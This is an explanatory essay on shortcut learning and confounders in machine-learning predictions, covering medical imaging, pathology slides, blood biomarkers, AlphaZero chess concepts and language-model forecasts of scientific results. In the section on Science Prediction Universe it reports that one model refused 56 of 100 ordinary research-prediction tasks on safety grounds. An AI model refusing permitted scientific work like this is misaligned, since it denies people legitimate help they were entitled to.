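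Kosinski and Wang point out that the source of the cue hardly matters for privacy. Someone who wants to identify gay people, for example in a country that punishes them, can use glasses and lighting as readily as jaw shape. Self-presentation is a confounder if the claim is about anatomy, but it is still good evidence for someone who only wants to predict sexual orientation.

Such a person's accuracy would depend on how rare the label is. In Kosinski and Wang's example, a model with an AUC of 0.91 scores 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores are gay. With Leuner's AUC of 0.68 from one photograph, only about 17 of the 100 would be gay if both groups' scores follow bell curves, compared with 7 in a random sample. In both cases, most of the men singled out would be straight, but the model's errors would not protect any of the men it singled out, gay or straight.

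### Changing an image to find the cue

Researchers had to think of mascara and camera angle as possible explanations before they could test them. The iris studies went on for ten years before anyone systematically checked for make-up. Counterfactual images, which a generative model alters just enough to change a classifier's answer, can suggest such explanations sooner. A heatmap can show that a network responds to the eyelids, while a counterfactual image might show the lashes getting darker.

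StylEx, a method from Google, produces these images in four steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier and then freeze it.
2. They train an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, together with a generator, which turns the numbers back into an image. The copy has to look like the original and get a similar score from the classifier, which pushes the generator to preserve the details that the classifier uses.
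3. They change one of the generator's numbers at a time, across many images, and record how much the classifier's score moves. The numbers that move it most are the candidate attributes.
4. They generate versions of the same image with more or less of each attribute, and people describe what has changed.

*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applies this approach to chest X-rays, with a separate classifier for each disease and a faster search in the third step.

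*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a Google study, adds a panel review. The researchers examined classifiers that predicted traits such as race and sex, and conditions such as high blood pressure, from photographs of the outside of the eye, fundus photographs and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and experts on the social side of medicine discussed whether each visual attribute was a known sign, a possible new one or a likely confounder.

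The researchers report that this mix of people found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. This is plausible because an attribute can have an explanation outside medicine. An engineer who studies iris texture may not think about who wears mascara, and a cardiologist may not know which patients a clinic photographs with which camera. The panel's conclusion is still only a hypothesis, however.

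### When the altered image misleads

Generated changes can be unrealistic. *TACE* (2024) criticises StylEx for often changing the shape of the whole organ, which produces anatomy that doesn't match any real condition. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that made diseased retinas look healthy by covering the damage with unnatural blood vessels. It also notes that StylEx-type images for a diabetic eye disease began to show signs of the disease before the classifier's output changed.

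Their own method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. They add noise to a real photograph, stop halfway, and then have the model remove the noise while steering each step towards the diagnosis they want. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. Eye doctors and AI experts asked to pick the odd one out could not distinguish the results from real images.

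If the diffusion model follows an ordinary classifier too closely, it can produce an image that gets a different diagnosis but looks the same as the original. To get visible changes, Ilanchezian and colleagues also use a second classifier, trained to resist tiny alterations, and limit how far its guidance can differ from the first one's. The resulting image may therefore partly show what the second classifier has learned, or what the diffusion model has learned as typical of the disease. If the first classifier relies on a faint pattern that people can't see, a convincing image that shows a familiar sign of the disease instead would be misleading.

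An attribute can also bundle several features together. Suppose researchers applied StylEx to the dating photographs and found that changing one of the generator's numbers made the jaw wider, the forehead smaller and the nostrils more visible. Either a difference in anatomy or a lower camera could explain these changes. The generator learns which features occur together in its training images, so it need not represent jaw shape and camera position with separate numbers. A panel looking at the result would still have to decide between anatomy and camera position, the same question that divides Wang and Kosinski from their critics.

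Real photographs can sometimes provide a better test. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's dataset includes 143 women photographed both with and without eye make-up. Researchers could run both images of each woman through a network that was not trained on any of these women, and count how often its prediction changes from "female" with make-up to "male" without it. Each woman's iris is the same in both images, so if predictions often changed in that direction and rarely in the other, that would be strong evidence that the network relies on make-up.

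## Gene changes from stained tissue slides

A thin slice of tumour is almost colourless, so a laboratory stains it before a pathologist looks at it under a microscope. The standard stains turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most other tissue pink. A pathologist can identify the type of cancer from the slide and judge how abnormal its cells are, but generally cannot tell which genes have mutated. Finding the mutations takes a laboratory test, such as DNA sequencing. Some researchers train networks to predict the test's result from the slide alone.

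The labels for these networks are more reliable than most of those in earlier sections, because a laboratory can repeat the test on the same tumour. But the cue a network uses could still be an effect of the mutation, another feature of the tumour, or the way a particular hospital stains its slides.

### Early results in lung and bowel cancer

Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018), in *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images*, used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions from many hospitals. A slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, so they cut each one into small tiles. Their network scored every tile for the ten genes that mutate most often in lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, and they averaged the scores over the slide. They trained and tuned the network on about 320 slides and tested it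 on 62 others. These are the six genes it predicted best:

| Gene | AUC | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| STK11 | 0.86 | 0.71–0.96 |
| EGFR | 0.83 | 0.63–0.98 |
| SETBP1 | 0.78 | 0.60–0.93 |
| TP53 | 0.76 | 0.63–0.87 |
| FAT1 | 0.75 | 0.51–0.94 |
| KRAS | 0.73 | 0.58–0.86 |

The margins are wide because few of the test slides had each mutation. About 12% of the patients in the collection had an EGFR mutation, which would be about seven of the 62 slides. Cell shape is a plausible mediator for two of the genes, STK11 and TP53, because mutations in them can change it. Pathologists do not routinely assess this change.

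On 63 slides from the team's own hospital in New York, the AUC for EGFR fell to 0.69. The hospital had preserved this tissue in formalin, whereas the training tissue was frozen. The labels were also less reliable, because about two thirds of them came from an antibody stain that detects only the two most common EGFR mutations. Some tumours labeled as having normal EGFR may therefore have had a different mutation. The AUC was 0.75 on the 22 slides with sequencing data, but with so few slides the true value could plausibly be between 0.50 and 0.97.

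*Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer* (Kather, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) reports more success with microsatellite instability (MSI), a defect in DNA repair found in about 15% of stomach and bowel cancers. MSI matters to doctors because tumours with it respond unusually well to immunotherapy. A network trained on TCGA bowel cancers had an AUC of 0.84 on 378 German patients from more than 20 clinics. Another, trained on stomach cancers from mostly non-Asian patients, had an AUC of only 0.69 on patients in Japan.

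The cue for MSI is at least partly visible to people. The networks gave high scores to regions with many immune cells and poorly organised tumour tissue, features that pathologists already associate with MSI. This makes the German result easier to believe than a similar AUC for a gene with no known effect on how tissue looks.

### The hospital's signature in a slide

Coudray and colleagues kept all the tiles from each slide in the same set, so they never tested the network on tissue it had trained on. But slides from the same hospital could still be in both the training and test sets. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) investigated how much this matters.

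Researchers trained networks to identify which hospital had sent a TCGA slide. For six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Hospitals differ in how they preserve tissue, which stain recipes they use, how long they leave the stain on, and how they scan and compress the images. The patients also differ, but a network given clinical facts about them instead of the slide identified the hospital with an average AUC of only 0.62.

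The usual remedy is to adjust every slide's colours to a common standard. This made the hospitals harder to identify, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method of adjustment. Colour correction had little effect on differences in texture. Howard and colleagues also added an artificial staining fault to some slides from a single hospital. A network could pick out those slides perfectly, and it still had an AUC of 0.93 after the researchers converted the images to greyscale.

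Networks trained for other purposes also encode which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) took 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions and tried to identify each slide's institution from two networks' features. Features from a network trained on everyday objects gave 70% accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers gave over 86%. As with race in chest X-ray models, this does not show that a cancer classifier uses the information.

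### Keeping each hospital in one group

Howard and colleagues changed how they divided the data to find out whether predictions depend on the hospital. Suppose there are six hospitals with 100 patients each, and a mutation affects 40%, 30%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 0% of their patients. If every hospital supplies both training and test slides, a network that recognises only the hospital can score each patient by their hospital's mutation rate and reach an AUC of 0.73, about the same as Coudray and colleagues reported for KRAS.

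Researchers could now put the hospitals into three groups by mutation rate, 40% with 0%, 30% with 10%, and 20% with 20%, so that each group has an overall rate of 20%. They train a network on two groups and test it on the third, repeating this until each group has been the test set. The network's training data includes no slides from the test hospitals, so it can't have learned their mutation rates and can only guess. Howard and colleagues call this method preserved-site cross-validation, and they use an optimisation program to make the groups' mutation rates as equal as possible.

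They compared it with ordinary splitting for 58 labels, including mutations, tumour types and facts about patients. The AUC fell by 0.07 on average. Of the 56 labels that networks could predict with ordinary splitting, 20 were no longer predictable.

| Label | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Genetic ancestry | Bowel | 0.88 | 0.80 |
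| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| RNF43 mutation | Bowel | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung (squamous) | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Mucus-producing type | Bowel | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Predictions mostly held up well for tumour types and grades that pathologists can see on a slide. They also held up well for several mutations, including TP53 in three cancers, BRAF in bowel cancer and STK11 in lung adenocarcinoma, which had been Coudray and colleagues' best result.

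An AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing. A network that relies on hospital-specific features can score this low if a new hospital's slides resemble those of a training hospital with a very different mutation rate. Such a low score can also occur by chance, and Howard and colleagues warn that some of these gene changes are rare enough for chance to affect the results.

AUC can fall even if a network was not using the hospital as a shortcut, because the network may have learned a real effect of the mutation and then failed to recognise it under unfamiliar staining. The colour-correction results suggest that this explains part of the loss. With the best correction method, 17.5% of predictable labels were lost when hospitals were kept separate in training and testing, compared with 36% without correction, even though the networks could still identify the hospital.

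A more specific test used breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry more often than networks that were not. This would be expected if the Chicago-trained networks associated Chicago's staining with African ancestry, but only three of the 20 patients in the test had European ancestry.

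Preserved-site splitting, unlike external validation, needs no new data, but neither method can detect when a model relies on cues that every hospital shares.

### Mutations that occur together

Some of those shared cues are biological. In 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues published an analysis of 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They compared real models with an ideal one that would predict a mutation only from that mutation's effects on tissue. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), the real models often depended on related mutations, the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells look) or its total number of mutations.

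Their main example is BRAF in bowel cancer. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with MSI. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the models used the two together to predict BRAF. BRAF was one of the mutations that passed Howard and colleagues' test, but keeping hospitals apart could not have exposed this problem, because a link between BRAF and MSI can be much the same at every hospital.

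A made-up example shows how well a model can predict a mutation using only such a link. Of 1,000 bowel tumours, 150 have MSI, and half of those have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 850, 34 have one. A model that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else will predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.80, but its AUC will be 0.50 both among tumours with MSI and among those without. A doctor who used it as a BRAF test would wrongly identify 75 tumours as having the mutation and miss 34 that have it.

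Dawood and colleagues tested real models in this way, for instance by looking only at tumours with MSI or only at high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially within these subgroups, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for the grade alone. It would be fairer to compare the grade alone with the grade combined with the model's score, as in the comparison for heart disease risk.

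Grade is a harder case than MSI. If a mutation makes cells grow in a more disorganised way, it raises the tumour's grade, which makes grade a mediator. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes part of the mutation's own effect, so accuracy would fall even for a model that relied only on that effect. If the mutation just tends to occur in high-grade tumours, the same fall would be a sign of confounding. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using slides alone, but they could introduce the mutation into tumour cells in the laboratory and check whether the cells' appearance changes.

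### When a correlated feature is good enough

Whether a model may rely on MSI to predict BRAF depends on what doctors do with the prediction. If they only want to decide which tumours to sequence first, a correlated feature is fair evidence. In the made-up example, sequencing the 150 tumours with MSI would find 75 of the 109 BRAF mutations. A hospital would have to check that the correlation held for its own patients, because if BRAF mutations were equally common among them with and without MSI, the model would be useless.

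The correlation isn't enough for choosing a drug, because MSI and BRAF mutations call for different treatments. Dawood and colleagues argue that a model that confuses them "lacks clinical utility" however high its overall AUC. The correlation also isn't enough to establish that BRAF mutations visibly change tissue. That would take a model that can distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours when both have MSI.

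The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes predictions of MSI and BRAF as having reached "clinical-grade performance", but calls those for KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA insufficient. For MSI, it cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies with a combined AUC of 0.94. If a BRAF model's high AUC comes largely from detecting MSI, the model may be ready for deciding whom to test but not for replacing the test.

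Good results for one cancer may not carry over to another. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* (2026), a model sorted endometrial tumours from an independent hospital cohort into four molecular types. Its AUC was 0.86 for tumours with abnormal p53, the protein that TP53 encodes, but only 0.72 for those with MSI or a related repair defect.

### Slide tests in clinical use

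In April 2026, the French company Waiv, formerly Owkin Dx, announced that its MSI screening tool, MSIntuit CRC, had received CE marking under the European Union's rules for diagnostic tests, which allows hospitals across the EU to use it. Only tumours that the tool does not rule out then need the standard MSI test.

Owkin reports that the tool can rule out 40% of bowel cancer patients while detecting about 95% of those with MSI. In a group of 1,000 patients, 150 of them with MSI, 400 would skip standard testing, including about eight who have MSI and might miss out on immunotherapy. Owkin puts the sensitivity of the standard tests at 92% to 95%, so they also miss some cases. For this use, the network can rely on something that accompanies MSI instead of detecting MSI itself, as long as it misses few cases at each hospital.

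In a blind validation on 600 patients, Owkin found sensitivities of 0.98 and 0.96 with two different scanners. If MSI was as common as usual, about 90 of the patients had it, so the scanners' results differed by about two patients. Comparing scanners tests one part of the hospital signature but not the staining. A French network of 34 pathology centres planned to adopt the tool, and its results there could show whether sensitivity stays this high across laboratories.

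In October 2024, Owkin still described MSIntuit as for research use only in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised seven algorithms for analysing whole slides by April 2026, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). Authorised slide tools do not necessarily involve genes. Artera's FDA-cleared tools, for example, estimate the risk posed by breast and prostate cancers (Artera, 2026).

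Laboratory tests are also getting faster, which reduces the benefit of a filter. CAP Today's *Biocartis gets European IVDR certification for Idylla CDx MSI test* (2026) describes a cartridge that gives an MSI result in under three hours. The cartridge is certified in Europe for choosing patients for a particular immunotherapy, a decision that MSIntuit leaves to a further test.

### Fragment length in blood DNA

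With tissue slides, researchers can often name a suspected correlate and then test for it. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, researchers instead examined the inside of a model to find out what it relied on. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the company Prima Mente trained a large model called Pleiades on these fragments and other human DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from a blood sample. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in early 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company investigated the classifier.

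Goodfire first used probes and found that Pleiades encoded both the length of a fragment and its methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. To find out which the classifier used, the team split the model's internal numbers into separate features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of that contribution, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to length.

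The team then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 measurements and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data, which came from an Oxford study of 81 people, about half with Alzheimer's. In a test on 25 people from another cohort, the AUC was 0.78 (margin of error 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a classifier based on methylation. These ranges are so wide that we can't conclude from this test that length predicts better than methylation.

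On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Goodfire is more cautious in its technical report, where it acknowledges that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's because of a confounder or the way the data was collected.

Sample handling is an obvious candidate. If a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, which changes the mix of fragment lengths. Suppose patients gave blood at a memory clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre with its own laboratory. Their samples could differ in fragment length for reasons unrelated to the disease. Matching the groups for age and sex, as the Oxford study did, would not prevent this.

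Some of Goodfire's results are weak evidence against this explanation. The classifier ranked DNA regions against one another within each person, which cancels any change that affects all regions equally, but a delay could affect some regions more than others. It also worked to some extent in a second cohort, but patients and volunteers may have followed different routes there too. On a Parkinson's dataset it did no better than chance (AUC 0.51), but that would rule out a general difference between patients' and volunteers' samples only if the Parkinson's samples were handled similarly.

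In a cheap, direct test, researchers could draw several tubes of blood from the same person, process them after different delays, and measure how much the classifier's score changes. If an ordinary delay shifted the score by as much as the average gap between patients and healthy people, the original result would be in serious doubt. They could also recruit new patients and volunteers at the same clinic and have a laboratory process all the samples in random order without knowing the diagnoses. If fragment length still predicted Alzheimer's, sample handling could not be the reason.

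## Chess concepts and research forecasts from models that outperform experts

In most of the earlier cases, people could not do the model's task at all. People can play chess and guess how an experiment will turn out, but some models do these tasks better than experts. When such a model disagrees with an expert, that no longer shows the model is wrong.

Game results show which chess player is stronger. The program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without learning from human games. This rules out many of the confounders in the medical studies, because AlphaZero had no images that could show which hospital or camera they came from. But we can't tell from its wins which ideas it uses, or whether people could learn them.

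### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network turns a position into numerical features and uses them to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The search explores how the game might continue. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, these features contain enough information to predict many human chess concepts.

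*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found limits to the overlap with human ideas in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people lack, or they may drop information that the network no longer needs.

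Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. They treat a concept as a direction among the network's features, meaning a list of weights, one for each feature. A position's score for the concept is the weighted sum of its features. A probe for race in an X-ray model works in much the same way, but training it requires X-rays with race labels. Nobody can label positions for a concept that people don't have, so the team used AlphaZero's own choices.

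From any position, the search finds one continuation that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The team looked for weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ stands for the features after *t* steps of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* steps of a rejected one. The preferred continuation then always scores at least as high on the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is the other way round. Among the possible weights, the method favours those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and ties the concept to few features.

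The positions came from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed on the best move. The stronger version had probably learned something about these positions late in its training.

One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 features, so a direction can easily meet a short list of such conditions by chance. They used two filters to remove useless or familiar concepts.

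The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The team used an older version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

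The second filter tests for novelty. The team collected the network's features for positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games, and worked out the main directions in which each set varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number of directions from either set. The novelty score is

‖*v* − *v*ₕ‖² − ‖*v* − *v*ₐ‖²,

where *v*ₕ is the closest match to the concept built from the human games and *v*ₐ the closest match built from AlphaZero's. A concept passed if this score was positive however many directions the team used. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

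The novelty filter compares games rather than ideas. Grandmasters may understand a plan that rarely appears in their games because their opponents prevent it. AlphaZero's network also learned from its own games, so it may represent those positions in more detail even if they contain nothing new. A test with human players was therefore essential.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally solved new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated or describe the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

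| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which makes up for the apparent loss of time. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. In another of the concept's puzzles, the player called one move useful but the follow-up "not natural".

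The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly statistically significant, but that seems too small. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. A sign test, which uses only the number of gains and losses, gives a *p*-value of 0.11.

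Nearly half of the total gain came from the first player, who had solved nothing at the start. A score of zero can only stay the same or rise, so some of this improvement may be luck. The second set of puzzles also differed from the first, and with only four per concept, one set could easily have been harder.

The paper describes no comparison group, so the players' gains might come from practice, or from learning that the answer is usually a surprising move, rather than from learning a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual moves. The same doubt applies to the ophthalmologists who learned to tell sex from retinal photographs.

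The researchers used the right comparison in their first filter, where the student network learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions. A similar comparison could work for people. Two players could study concept A and two others concept B, then all four could solve new puzzles on both. If each pair improved more on the concept it had studied, practice and a general taste for surprising moves could not explain the difference. Four players would still be a small sample, but more grandmasters could take part.

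Matching AlphaZero's move also does not necessarily mean playing better. A queen sacrifice may be the best move for a program that finds every follow-up, but a bad one for a person who makes a mistake three moves later. Players could test this by playing out the positions against a strong opponent, starting sometimes with AlphaZero's move and sometimes with their own, and comparing the results.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

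We can also check a research forecast independently by comparing it with the experiment's eventual result, much as we can check a heart attack prediction by waiting to see who has one. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used studies that were already finished. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, changing the result but leaving the background and methods alone. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "increases" to "decreases". The test, called BrainBench, is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

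Language models predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The team did not ask them which abstract was real. They measured each version's perplexity,

exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

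The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Every model beat the human average. Human accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66.2%, among the fifth of participants who rated their own expertise highest for each abstract.

Given these figures, an expert's disagreement is still a good reason to doubt a model's prediction. Suppose that a typical model and a typical expert make independent errors, which is roughly plausible because the difficulty of an abstract for models correlated only weakly (0.15) with its difficulty for people. The two would then disagree on about 42% of abstracts, and the model would be right in 72% of those cases and the expert in the other 28%. When the two agreed, they would be right 88% of the time, more often than the model alone.

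*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that adding a person to a team of models always improved the team's accuracy. The study used 100 abstracts that the language model GPT-4 had altered, because the gap between people and models was smaller on those.

### Memorised papers and clues in the wording

A model may pick the real abstract only because it saw the paper in its training data or because the altered version reads less naturally.

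Luo and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing a model's perplexity on a text with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not.

However, the test is not sensitive enough to rule out memorisation. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and the results for those papers overlapped heavily with the results for papers that were not. The team suggests that models store papers that appear only once in the training data as general patterns instead of memorising them. That may be true, but if so, the test could not have detected those papers.

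The dates are somewhat better evidence. The training data for three of the four model families ended between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Some of the studies could have been online earlier as preprints, in which case one might expect the models to do better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, but they did not.

Luo and colleagues' best check for memorisation was to train new models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, was right 63% of the time, about the same as the experts. One with 774 million parameters reached 72%, which memorising the test papers cannot explain. Its lead over the experts was about 9 percentage points, half that of the larger existing models. The rest of the larger models' lead may come from their size,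 their broader training data or some leakage.

To test whether the models relied on clues in the wording, the team gave them only the sentences with altered results. The models did much worse than with the whole abstract, and they also did worse when the team replaced sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models therefore use each study's background and methods, and awkward phrasing in the altered sentences can't be the main explanation for their performance.

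But the background can contain clues too, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result. They may mention a brain region in the first sentence because it turned out to matter, or introduce a puzzle that their finding solves. A model can use such hints to pick the result that fits the abstract, even if it could not have predicted that result from the experimental plan. People had the same hints, so the comparison with experts is fair, but both may be worse at forecasting new studies than their scores suggest.

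*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds to this concern. Its models learned from scientific text in reverse order and still did very well on BrainBench. A person forecasting a result reasons from the methods to the outcome, but these models read the abstract from end to beginning. Their success suggests that the benchmark measures how well the parts of an abstract fit together, which is related to forecasting but easier.

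### Newer models and unpublished results

Later benchmarks limit such clues. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models and experts read a description of each experiment and predicted the outcome, sometimes as a number or in their own words. The models could not search the web.

The 15 models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%, so the best models were only slightly ahead. They included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. These scores are not comparable with the 81% on BrainBench, where a guess is right half the time.

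Experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes were predictable without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they rated impossible to predict this way and about 80% on those they rated very feasible. They averaged about 20% overall, so at most about a fifth of their answers can have been in the second group. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

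On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. This may be because the researchers measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the gap between the two perplexities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's internal probabilities may contain information about its errors that its self-ratings do not.

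Strong disagreement from an expert who considers the outcome predictable therefore deserves attention, but it doesn't show who is right, because the models also did better on questions that experts considered predictable.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, partly on tasks where memorisation was impossible. The researchers gave 12 models a computer, web access and up to eight hours to rank a set of experiments by outcome, for example chemical reactions by yield. They ran one of the models with two different amounts of reasoning, which made 13 agents in total. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

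One hundred tasks came from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478, but refused 56 of these tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra attempted all of them and scored 0.431. Agents that came across identifying details of the original study did not do detectably better.

Another 16 tasks used unpublished laboratory results. The agents received details such as protein sequences, solvents and quantities, which left little room for clues in the wording. Twelve of the 13 agents ranked the experiments significantly better than chance. Among the 11 that completed at least nine tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

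This is good evidence that models can predict some new results without having seen the answers. It doesn't show that they predict them better than scientists, because the comparison is with random rankings. Accuracy also depended heavily on what the experiment measured. Every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand.

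The agents tended to make the same mistakes. On the published experiments, their rankings correlated more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared simple assumptions, such as that more of some property always improves the outcome. On BrainBench, abstracts that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others, with a correlation of 0.75. Agreement between several models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent experts.

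### Looking for contradictions

In mathematics, a proof checker mechanically verifies every step of the 2026 AI proofs that exist in a formal language, so people don't have to judge whether the argument is convincing. They still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

A forecast can't be checked the way a proof can, and the true answer may not be known for years. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers contradict one another. Researchers don't need to know the correct answers, only a rule that the correct answers to two or more questions must satisfy together. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong.

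Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards. One way to make an equivalent board is to swap the colours of all the pieces, turn the board round and let the other side move. Suppose an engine gives White an 80% chance of winning the original position but gives Black only 30% in the swapped one. The true chance is the same in both, so even someone who can't judge the position can tell that at least one estimate is wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

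Some of GPT-4's forecasts of future sports records moved in both directions over time. The record time for a race can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. If a model predicts a record of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 seconds for 2035, we can tell without waiting until 2035 that at least one forecast is wrong.

A model can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. A chess engine that rates every position as equal is always consistent. An agent that always ranks electrolytes by the same irrelevant property will give consistent rankings, and so will other agents that make the same assumption. A network that only recognises which hospital an X-ray came from could give the same score to the X-ray and a slightly rotated copy.

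A consistency check can reveal a shortcut if researchers change something that affects only the shortcut. To test whether a model relies on clues in the wording, they could write several descriptions of a planned experiment, with the same methods but different introductions, and have the model predict the result from each. If the predictions often differed, the model would be relying partly on the introduction. Consistent predictions would make that less likely, but they could still be wrong.

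## What the tests in these cases can and cannot settle

Researchers experiment on the model's input when they rewrite the introduction to a planned study and check whether the forecast changes. Most of the evidence in the other cases is weaker, because researchers analysed images that hospitals or dating sites had already collected. The table compares the cases, with a dash for any question that does not apply or that the studies did not test.

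| Prediction | Elsewhere | Named cue | What the cue explains | Independent check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, chest X-ray | AUC 0.91–0.98 at other US hospitals | Partly: brightness, view | Grey levels alone reach 0.77 | None | Real information, source unknown |
| Race, heart ultrasound | AUC 0.63–0.71 | Illness, age and sex | Records alone reach 0.62 | None | Confounding may explain most of it |
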